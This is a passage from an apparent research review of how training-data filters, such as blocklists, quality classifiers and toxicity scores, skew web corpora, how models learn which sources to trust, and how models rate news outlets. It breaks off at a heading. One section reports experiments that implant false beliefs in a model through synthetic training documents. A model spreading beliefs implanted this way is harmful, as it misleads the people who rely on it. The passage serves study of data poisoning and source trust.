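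They then used a model trained on 60 million geotagged tweets to estimate each page's dialect of English, so they didn't have to guess who had written it. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because a model trained on tweets could mistake swearing or slang on a web page for dialect.

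Only 0.07% of pages in the finished corpus were in African American English. The word list accounts for little of this scarcity, since the share would have been only about 0.11% if the list had removed none of these pages. They may have been rare in the crawl, other filters may have removed them, or the dialect model may have missed many.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using word blocklists on web text, and practice has partly followed. RefinedWeb did not apply one to page text because its team feared losing legal and medical pages. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) used the same list for ELMOD, a small German model from the Fraunhofer research institute, but removed a page only if listed words made up more than 0.5% of it. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with rules that delete individual bad lines. This kept 27.2 billion tokens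 instead of 23.4 billion, and the test model scored slightly higher. Other filters also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to dropping the list.

### How unequal errors change a corpus

Suppose a crawl contains 900,000 pages by group A and 100,000 by group B. In each group, 10% of pages are offensive, and the filter catches 90% of those. But it also wrongly removes 5% of A's harmless pages and 30% of B's.

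| Invented numbers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Offensive pages that the filter misses | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless pages that it keeps | 769,500 | 63,000 |
| Pages in the corpus | 778,500 | 64,000 |

Group B's share falls from 10% to 7.6%, although its members were no more offensive than anyone else. The filter still makes the right decision on 92% of pages, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy might be satisfied. B's remaining pages are slightly more likely to be offensive than A's (1.6% against 1.2%) because the filter removed so many of B's harmless ones.

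The effect grows when filters follow one another. What matters is the share of each group's pages that a filter keeps:

B-to-A ratio afterwards = B-to-A ratio before × (share of B kept / share of A kept)

Here the filter keeps 64% of B's pages and 86.5% of A's, so it multiplies the ratio of B's pages to A's by 0.74. Three filters in a row with the same effect would multiply the ratio by about 0.41, and B's share would fall to 4.3%. The groups could be speakers of two dialects or two kinds of news site.

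### What a quality classifier rewards

In 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3's training data to distinguish text that OpenAI considered good from a random sample of Common Crawl. The good text consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI then used the classifier to favour pages that resembled the good text.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small on its own. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score about one percentage point higher, as was a quadrupling of the number of students. Subject mattered far more. An opinion piece entirely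 about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on average, than one about food.

The researchers also tested whether the filter could tell reliable news from unreliable news. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets that it rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples that large, this p-value implies that the shares of the two sets passing the filter would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points at any cut-off. The filter gave high scores to a style of writing that unreliable outlets can also use.

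OpenAI's examples of good text also combined conflicting judgments. Since OpenAI never released its Reddit-linked pages, Gururangan and colleagues used an open imitation called OpenWebText. Its ten most common sites included the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*, which had 58,000 pages. A classifier trained on OpenAI's examples therefore learns to favour text that resembles the *Mail* as well as text that resembles Wikipedia, whose editors prohibit most uses of the *Mail*.

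In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) matched the sites in OpenWebText to the same reliability ratings. At least 12% (272,000) of the rated documents that also appeared in the training data of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, came from outlets with low or mixed reliability. Popularity on Reddit clearly did not work as a reliability filter, and GPT-2 learned from those outlets' own articles as well as from what others wrote about them.

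### Classifiers that learn from another model

In many newer corpora, a language model supplies the examples of good text. Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to imitate 410,000 of these ratings and tested it on the other 50,000, treating Llama's ratings as correct. They then ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The resulting corpus, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 10% of the original.

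This filtering improved benchmark scores. Test models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for models trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

But the classifier's accuracy figure measures agreement with Llama, which Penedo and colleagues had told to concentrate on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical papers. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally more text about education, history and politics than FineWeb does, and less about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse than one trained on FineWeb at predicting tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan and Gab, two lightly moderated sites, so the classifier probably disfavours informal writing in general.

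Llama's ratings can affect models that have no other connection to Llama. Suppose it gives herbal-medicine pages a 2 and hospital pages a 4 even when they are equally accurate. The classifier would learn this difference and drop the herbal pages. A new model trained on FineWeb-Edu would then see few of them, and if that model later rated pages for another corpus, it might score unfamiliar herbal pages even lower. Training models on FineWeb-Edu is common. *SmolLM2* (2025), for instance, reports that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, another filtered corpus, worked well as the English web text for a small model.

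Nobody seems to have traced an outlet's reputation through a chain like this. A reputation would be harder to pass on than a preference for textbooks, because the classifier processes a page's text and not its address. A rating model biased against the *Harbor Ledger* could mark down its articles only if something in them revealed their source.

Other developers have copied this method with a different rating model. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a corpus whose developers translated FineWeb-Edu's instructions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Gold and colleagues had a Mistral model rate 1.4 million German pages. DCLM's classifier works more like GPT-3's, but was trained on question-and-answer text.

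| Corpus or model | Text that its quality classifier treats as good |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Wikipedia, books, pages popular on Reddit |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages that Llama 3 rated educational |
| DCLM (2024) | Instruction data for chatbots, Reddit explanations |
| Portuguese corpus (2025) | Pages that GPT-4o rated educational |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | DCLM's examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations |
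| ELMOD (2026) | Pages that a Mistral model rated educational |

Wikipedia has also kept some of its influence. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of how 16 filters treat African American English, includes a classifier from the RedPajama corpus that separates "Wikipedia-like text from others". The title of *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) suggests that newer classifiers may also favor Wikipedia's style, but under the label "educational". If they do, a false page written in an encyclopedic tone could pass a filter that removes a true page written in another style.

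### Toxicity scores

The best-known toxicity score comes from Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to moderate online comments. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A developer who uses it to remove high-scoring pages from a corpus therefore applies Jigsaw's standard for online comments to novels, court testimony and song lyrics.

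Gehman and colleagues, who used Perspective themselves, cite research showing that such tools overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". The tools do this partly because they rely heavily on particular words, including swearwords and slurs, whatever the writer meant by them. Gururangan and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective's scores match the attitudes of white, conservative, female raters, who tend to perceive African American English as more toxic.

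Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering a corpus with Perspective could reduce the amount of text by African American authors, and that a model trained on the rest might then work less well on text by non-white users. They based this prediction on the tool's known errors. The 42% loss in C4 was measured, but it came from filtering with a word list, not with Perspective.

A toxicity filter would also weakly filter for reliability. In OpenWebText, less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (the correlation between reliability and toxicity was −0.35). Removing toxic documents would therefore tend to remove a larger share of the text from unreliable outlets than from reliable ones, even if the filter used no reliability ratings. The effect would be small, since only 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText counted as toxic.

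### What recent corpora disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies for removing harmful text from training data. Reports from 2025 and 2026 often describe quality classifiers in some detail. The OLMo 3 team removed spam and adult sites with an "expanded blocklist", then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. The team also added a separate copy of Wikipedia, which made up 0.04% of the training mix. The copy dates from March 2023, more than a year before the Wikipedia editors' ruling on the ADL.

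Nvidia used three classifiers to sort 6.3 trillion tokens of English web text into five levels of quality, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025). It trained a later model only on the medium level and above, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers reused about 4.28 trillion tokens that Nvidia's classifiers had already sorted.

Developers have begun to rewrite mediocre pages as well as delete them. Gold and colleagues used a model to turn German pages that narrowly failed their quality test into text more like a textbook or blog post. Rewriting keeps a page's subject but can remove wording that might have helped a reader or a model recognise its source.

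No published corpus seems to filter by a news-reliability score like NewsGuard's. ELMOD comes closest. For its German web text, Gold and colleagues blocked sites on the Toulouse list, and they mention "fake news" among the categories of undesirable content the list covers. An outside judgment of news sites' reliability therefore shaped the model's training. But the list is yes-or-no rather than a score, and they did not measure how removing those sites affected the model's beliefs.

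A developer who wanted a reliability filter could easily find one. *CRED-1* (2026) is an open list of 2,672 low-credibility sites, intended for warning people about misinformation. It merges an older list of dubious sites with one drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Only 193 sites appear in both, so more than nine in ten come from only one list. When the two lists give a site labels of different severity, CRED-1 uses the harsher one. This may be sensible for a warning that readers can ignore, but it is less sensible for a filter that deletes everything the site has published from the training data.

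Developers might also need less filtering than they use. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data, and reports that the full DCLM pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the original text. However, Gold and colleagues' test models did worst when trained on text that the basic filters had rejected. Each test run used only 20 billion tokens, and a model that trains on so little text may depend more on its quality.

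All this evidence comes from developers who chose to publish. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their filtering methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", even when they release the finished model. So the lack of a reliability filter in open corpora is only weak evidence that the most widely used chatbots were trained without one.

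## Experiments in which a model learns which source to believe

A corpus with no reliability filter includes outlets that contradict each other, and training treats every page alike. A model could still learn more from some outlets than from others. Suppose it has trained on a thousand *Harbor Ledger* stories, most of which the rest of the corpus contradicts, and then trains on a new *Ledger* story about a bridge closure. If it learns less from that story than it would have if another paper had published it, the earlier documents have changed what it learns from a later one. A rater's verdict on the *Ledger* might have the same effect.

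Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. It is implicit here because it arose from ordinary training that was not designed to produce it.

### Random strings as sources

The researchers took the 4,000 most popular people in a database of notable figures and gave each a random string as an alias. They wrote two kinds of short document. A definition links an alias to a person, while a question-and-answer document states one fact about the person but uses only the alias. Every definition begins with a tag, a random string of six characters. One tag represents a reliable source and another represents an unreliable one.

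The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag matched the questions and answers. For example, one document linked the alias xyz to Cleopatra, and another gave "Queen" as the answer to what xyz did. Definitions with the unreliable tag didn't match. One document linked abc to Socrates, but the answers about abc were wrong for Socrates, such as placing him in the UK. Each tag covered about 1,000 people. The model trained on five questions about each person and went through the set 20 times, so it had many chances to learn that only the reliable tag comes before useful information.

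The training data in stage two covers new people with new aliases and contains no questions. For example, the model trains on a definition that links the alias bgn to Charles Darwin, with a tag in front. The researchers then ask what bgn did, and a model that has absorbed the definition will answer "scientist".

Pythia answered more of these questions correctly when the new definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs.

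This is hard to explain unless the model learned in stage one which tag to trust. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, and each run used new ones. The definition of bgn is correct whichever tag comes before it. Stage two has no questions, so absorbing one definition more than another doesn't improve the model's training score. The model also learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, which suggests that it memorised both but made more use of one.

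Because of this habit, the model learned less from a true statement when the definition of bgn had the unreliable tag. A model could also learn less from true statements by an outlet that had a bad record but then improved.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect was stronger in larger models, and in Pythia models it first became noticeable at 1 billion weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected this, because a model can only detect that the definition of abc is wrong if it has learned that Socrates did not live in the UK. Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models showed the effect too. So did an image classifier and, weakly, a tiny model trained from scratch on aliases for numbers, so pretraining on language isn't necessary. The researchers also list T5, which has a different design, as a replication, but their appendix shows a clear effect in one of T5's two-stage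 tests and apparently none in the other.

The tags in the main experiment were perfectly informative, which no real outlet is. The researchers therefore varied the tags' accuracy, so that at 95%, for example, 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. At 50%, where the tags carry no information, the model treated them alike. As accuracy rose, it increasingly favored definitions with the reliable tag. At 95%, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that showed which were true, so the source's record outweighed the evidence about the particular claim. If models treat real outlets the same way, they could absorb a respected newspaper's occasional errors more than a disreputable one's occasional accurate scoops.

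Word order also made a large difference. The effect appeared reliably only when the person's name came last, as in "bgn Darwin", whether the tag came before or after the alias. This fits the reversal curse, a known weakness in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Real verdicts come in many wordings, and a model may learn much more from some than from others.

### An unknown tag that beat the reliable one

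Some definitions in stage two had a third tag that had not appeared in stage one. The researchers then asked the model directly for the name behind each alias, a type of question also absent from stage one. The model named Darwin and the others correctly most often when the definition had the new tag, less often when it had the reliable tag, and least often when it had the unreliable one.

The new tag came first, although it should have come between the other two if stage one had simply taught the model to trust one and distrust the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. When they trained the model on both stages' documents together, the reliable tag did better than the new one. Perhaps stage one tied the familiar tags to the particular questions it contained, which would leave a new tag more flexible, but they did not test this.

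The ranking of the two familiar tags is therefore more certain than how an unknown source, such as a site whose articles a filter has removed, would rank.

### Two explanations

The first explanation concerns what happens during training. The direction in which a training step shifts the weights comes from the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on the current document changes as each weight changes. Let d be the gradient for the definition of bgn and q the gradient for a question and answer about bgn. A small step of size s on the definition then changes the error on the question by roughly

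change in error on the question ≈ −s × (d · q)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product d · q is positive, and training on the definition also makes "scientist" a more likely answer. If the product is zero, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering the question.

According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, stage one moves the weights to a point where the gradients of reliable-tag definitions align with those of their questions. For the unreliable tag, such alignment would have made the training answers worse. The researchers compared the gradients of new definitions and their questions before stage two began, and found that they pointed in more similar directions when the definitions had the reliable tag.

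Another measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no such advantage and possibly the opposite. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because

distance² = |d|² + |q|² − 2(d · q)

and the gradients were longer with the reliable tag. Longer gradients can be further apart even when they point in more similar directions.

It is less clear why training would produce the alignment. One theory is that training on small batches of documents favours weights at which gradients agree, and this bias fades as the batches grow. The effect did fade with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But large batches also made the model worse at everything else, so this result is only weak support for the theory.

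The second explanation, selective retrieval, concerns what happens when the model answers. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they carry, and learn in stage one to use only the reliable ones. How easily it could use the definition of bgn would then depend on where that definition was stored.

To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity during questions about an alias to predict which tag the definition had. The classifier failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So in the main experiment, the model probably wasn't retrieving the source of its information about bgn. It might still search only where reliable definitions are stored and retrieve noise for the rest, though it is odd that the classifier could not detect that either.

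The explanations are compatible, and gradient alignment has somewhat better evidence. The classifier's failure may matter more to anyone who wants to audit a model. If the same failure occurs with real outlets, a model that discounted an outlet's claims during training might carry no easily readable sign of this when it answers.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as a kind of inference, in which the reliability of a source is a hypothesis that would explain other facts in the training data. This describes what the model achieves well, but it doesn't explain how ordinary training produces it.

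### Newspapers that agree with the majority

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) used sources that look more like news outlets. They invented 1,000 people and gave each conflicting biographies, some of which began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported one group's version or the other's. The rest, who served as the test, had one biography from each group and no extra ones.

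Llama 2 showed almost no preference between the two groups' accounts of the test people when the extra biographies supported both groups equally. When nine in ten supported the first group, the model came to favour that group's accounts. This preference grew with training and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

Llama 2 also had preferences from pretraining. When a biography in newspaper style conflicted with one in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 64% of test statements, where 50% would mean no preference. It favored correctly spelled biographies over poorly spelled ones in about 60%. The researchers could erase the preference for newspaper style by supporting both styles equally in further training, and reverse it by supporting the novel style nine times out of ten.

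Li and colleagues suggest that models acquire such preferences in pretraining because formal text agrees more often with the rest of the corpus. They did not test this in pretraining itself, which would have cost too much. If they are right, a model learns to trust sources that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. It would trust a paper less for being the first to correct a widespread error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that a source could seem reliable because popular conspiracy theories support it. A rater that checks claims against evidence could in principle correct for this, but only if training gave its verdicts enough weight relative to all the other pages.

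### Putting a site's address on its pages

The tags in these experiments resemble web addresses, which developers already have for every web page. Two groups have studied the effect of including the address, or something like it, in training text.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. Their training text was invented biographies. An eighth of it, the useful part, covered people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest, which they called junk, covered 100 million people, so many that the model had almost no chance to learn about any of them. Adding the junk cut the amount the model stored from the useful part by a factor of 20, although those facts appeared just as often as before. When every useful biography began with a special marker, the amount fell by only a factor of two.

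Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting Wikipedia's address at the start of its articles, and conclude that a model can detect which sites are rich in knowledge without anyone telling it. The marker did help the model store one group of documents in preference to another. But the junk biographies were no less true than the others, only too rare to learn, and junk that repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people did no harm. The model learned to favour repetition, so it might also favour a site that published one false story in a thousand versions.

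In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's real address before each page for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the higher score.

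A natural explanation is that the model had learned which sites to trust, but the follow-up tests don't establish this.

| What came before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% |
| Site address | 56.7% |
| A random string for each site | 56.7% |
| A short topic label written by another model | 56.6% |
| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2% |

The random strings show that the model did not need information about a site's name or reputation. It could still have learned which strings came before good pages. But topic labels worked almost as well, and a label such as "Technology leader biography" doesn't identify a site. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses, and their results fit both: the model may prioritise documents from useful sources or topics, or the labels may help it organise what it learns, with no ranking by quality. They ran each experiment only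 once, to save money, though they expect little variation between runs.

Addresses affected the finished model's answers too. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address in front of the question, and 53.6% with 4chan's. The model had learned to predict what comes after each address, so with 4chan's it may have been imitating the site, wrong answers included, rather than distrusting it. A model could learn to imitate a site's users very well and still absorb every falsehood on the site.

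Later work found limits to the method. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with topic labels and with quality scores from a classifier, and found that addresses sped up training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with a known hidden structure. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring that structure from a short prompt, but about as good when the prompt was long. A model trained with labels may therefore need more text to recognise an unlabelled source.

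### Training on text marked as false

Fact-checkers state explicitly that a claim is false, so a model doesn't have to infer it from the rest of the corpus. The evidence so far is discouraging about whether such statements prevent a model from absorbing the claim.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The model then used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for an oven, and its advice on bakery safety also reflected the false claim. For most claims, the model's belief weakened only slightly when it was told that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles.

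Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers calling the documents false reduced belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but not in plausible falsehoods. A corpus that repeats a rumour many times with "false" attached might therefore teach a model to believe the rumour.

They also rewrote the documents to mention well-known, credible people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. This did not change how strongly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the reduction.

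This result seems to conflict with that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but the set-ups differ. Here, all the documents in a set supported the same claim, so no person or institution built up a record of being wrong. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so 40,000 may have been enough to outweigh a modest distrust of some sources. Still, Llama 3.3 would have learned about the real institutions in pretraining. If strong prior views about which sources to trust had affected how it learned, the results should probably have differed between sources.

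Even a plain denial can have a limited effect. In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when they asked it who an alias referred to, but not when they asked about facts such as the person's country.

Models also handle stated reliability badly in prompts, where they don't have to remember it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's answer and a statement of how often the predictor was right. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a predictor that is right with probability r should change the log-odds of its answer (the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) by

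ln(3r / (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, which is pure chance, the change should be 0. It should be −1.8 at 5% and −3.5 at 1%, because a predictor that is nearly always wrong is good evidence against its own answer. But both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer at 25%, and even at 0%. They also moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%. A low NewsGuard score next to a retrieved article might therefore reduce the article's influence less than the score implies, though models could treat news ratings differently from an abstract predictor's percentages.

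### From random tags to real ratings

Research on human readers distinguishes presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report. *Whose Facts Win* applies this distinction to language models. An outside rater's verdict is a form of reputed credibility, but the tags and invented newspapers in the training experiments above gained trust by agreeing with other documents. None of those experiments gave a model a rater's report on a source and then measured what the model learned from that source.

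There is some reason to think such a report could work. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a finding by Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans that fine-tuning a model on plain statements makes it assign higher probability to their logical consequences. The sentence "The *Ledger*'s stories are often false" implies that its story about the bridge may be false. But the model would have to apply that sentence while training on the story, or combine the two when someone asks about the bridge, and the poor results with disclaimers suggest that it may do neither.

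*TRACE* (2025) fine-tuned a small IBM model on stated reliability scores, training it to read an article and predict a score from 0.1 to 1.0. The test used sources that were absent from the training data, so that the model would have to judge the writing instead of memorising which outlets scored well. This is one way to build scores into a model on purpose, but a model that can predict a low score for an article may still absorb the article's claims.

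Real training text also makes it harder to connect a claim to its source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag beside each statement. Ordinary pretraining text has no label of origin, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. An article that mentions the *Ledger* by name gives the model a clue to its source, but a copy on another site may not. The small size of the models matters less, because the effect grew with size, though nobody has shown how far that trend continues.

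Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that a rater's page would give the *Ledger* a high score for one copy and a low score for the other. They would then train both copies on the same *Ledger* story about the bridge and ask each whether the bridge was open. Different answers would show that the rating had changed what the model learned from the outlet.

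A rating could also affect how much a model trusts an outlet even if the model never connects the two. If journalists who believed the *Ledger*'s low score published more articles contradicting the paper, the *Ledger* would disagree with most of the corpus. The invented newspapers lost trust under the same condition.

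## Audits that ask models to rate news outlets

The training experiments used invented sources, so the researchers knew why a model trusted one more than another. In an audit, researchers ask a finished model to rate real outlets, then compare its ratings with an outside rater's. The ratings usually agree to some extent, but researchers can't easily tell why.

Suppose a model rates the *Harbor Ledger* 0.2 out of 1 and NewsGuard gives it 20 out of 100. The model may have inherited its rating by training on NewsGuard's score or on text that repeated it. Or the *Ledger* may have a bad reputation, and both ratings may draw on the same complaints from readers and rival papers. Or the model may have judged the paper's content, from articles in its input or training data, and reached the same conclusion as NewsGuard's analysts.

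### Rating a site from its address

The largest of these audits is Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), whose 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Yang and Menczer used the 7,523 sites that appeared in both Lin and colleagues' merged list of expert ratings and a ranking of the web's most popular sites. They gave each model only a site's address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. GPT-4o rated Reuters 1.0, and the other eight models all rated it above 0.9.

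The models were not given any articles, so their ratings had to come from training. All three explanations remain possible, because a model could still draw on articles it had trained on.

Among models from the same company, larger models more often declined to rate a site, usually an obscure one. Smaller models more often gave a rating without the knowledge to support it. Only 3,077 of the sites (41%) received ratings from all nine models. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that some models confused one organisation with another, or rated a site they had failed to identify. Five of the nine took aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund (aldf.org), so they had not learned a rater's verdict on the right organisation.

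### Why the models agree with each other

Yang and Menczer measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which two raters rank the sites. The correlation averaged 0.79 between pairs of models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts.

These figures count against the simplest version of inheritance. If each model had learned the experts' ranking imperfectly, and the models' errors were unrelated, two models would correlate at only about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. The partial correlation estimates how far they would still agree after removing whatever the expert ranking explains:

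(0.79 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.72

The models' ratings therefore have much in common that the expert list does not share. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of outlets in training data that is largely the same across companies. If so, the ratings would reflect each outlet's reputation in that shared data, although some of the descriptions could come from a rater.

The models could also have learned one rater's judgments and not the others'. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) report in *LLMs Left, right, and center* that the six sets of ratings behind the merged list correlate with each other at 0.32 to 0.90. A model that had accurately learned one set could therefore match the merged list only moderately well.

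Yang and Menczer propose that developers might include credibility ratings in pretraining or fine-tuning, which should improve a model's results on their audit whether or not the ratings were right.

Prama and Islam (2025) used almost the same prompt in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* to have nine models rate Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other and 0.45 with the experts' ratings. If Western raters had covered few of these outlets, inherited ratings are unlikely to explain why the models agreed so closely.

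The comparison with experts is weaker evidence because the experts were 32 mostly young people from journalism and media studies. Two newspapers received a perfect average of 1.0, but perhaps only a few people rated them, since each average left out anyone who didn't know the newspaper.

Prama and Islam also report that the models gave outlets they labelled as linked to the Awami League, one of the two main parties, credibility scores about 1.5 times as high as those they linked to its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. The comparison uses the models' own party labels because the experts had labelled 19 of the 20 outlets independent. The result could mean that the models trusted papers because of their politics, or only that they guessed "Awami League" for well-known papers.

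### Whether the models judge content

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. They asked the models to label each outlet reliable or unreliable, without defining reliability.

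The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They did worse on the outlets it rated reliable. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of these unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 916 of the outlets, and the models often matched more than 90% of its high and low credibility ratings. Llama 4 Maverick called 77% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 75%, so part of the two models' success in identifying unreliable outlets came from their tendency to call outlets unreliable.

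Loru and colleagues then gave the models only each outlet's web address, without the homepage. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. If the models had mainly been judging content, their scores should have fallen further. The homepage text would usually have included the outlet's name too, so even the higher scores may not have come from judging content.

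Models may still be able to judge content, because a homepage is mostly headlines and seldom shows things NewsGuard's analysts look for, such as whether a site corrects its errors. But when GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called a site reliable, they often gave "local news" as a keyword. That is a discouraging sign, because a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon could benefit simply by looking like local news.

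In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) provide better evidence that a model can reach a rater's verdict by assessing an outlet's content. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets and withheld the outlets' names. Llama 3.3 compared each article with Google search results and labelled it factual, mixed or misleading. A decision tree, a simple set of learned yes-or-no rules, then used each outlet's totals to predict which of five factuality levels Media Bias/Fact Check had given it. The prediction was right for 90% of outlets, and for 95% when recent articles counted for more.

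For comparison, Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted an older method of asking GPT-3.5 a series of questions about an outlet, which relies on what the model learned in training. It was right for 85% of outlets, and most of its errors were among 30 outlets that appeared after the models' release. The model could not have learned those outlets' ratings or reputations because they did not exist when it was trained.

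However, the method that used articles had help because its decision tree learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's own labels, and the search results may also have included fact-checks of the same stories. The method's success shows that a system designed to judge articles can reproduce a rater's verdicts, but a chatbot given only an outlet's name has no such procedure to follow.

### The comparison with human readers

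Loru and colleagues also compared models with people on 27 Italian outlets. Fifty non-expert Italian adults chose five of six criteria, ranked them by importance, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles, and decided whether the outlet was reliable. Software agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps.

The agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, along with many that it considered reliable. People's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that people accepted.

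The agents and the people both ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents usually put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it. Professional raters check ownership, though NewsGuard gives it only 7.5 points out of 100. So the agents don't seem to have copied NewsGuard's weights, but they may have learned from professional writing about how to assess a news site. A model could learn a rater's method this way without adopting its verdict on any particular outlet.

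Loru and colleagues warn of "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking. Removing the homepages had only a small effect, which gives this concern some support. The comparison with people gives it less, because Loru and colleagues suggest that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about the content, yet those people matched NewsGuard no better than chance. Someone who looks up a NewsGuard score also relies on checking done by others, but they know who did it, while a user who receives an inherited verdict from a chatbot may not.

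### Models that name the rater

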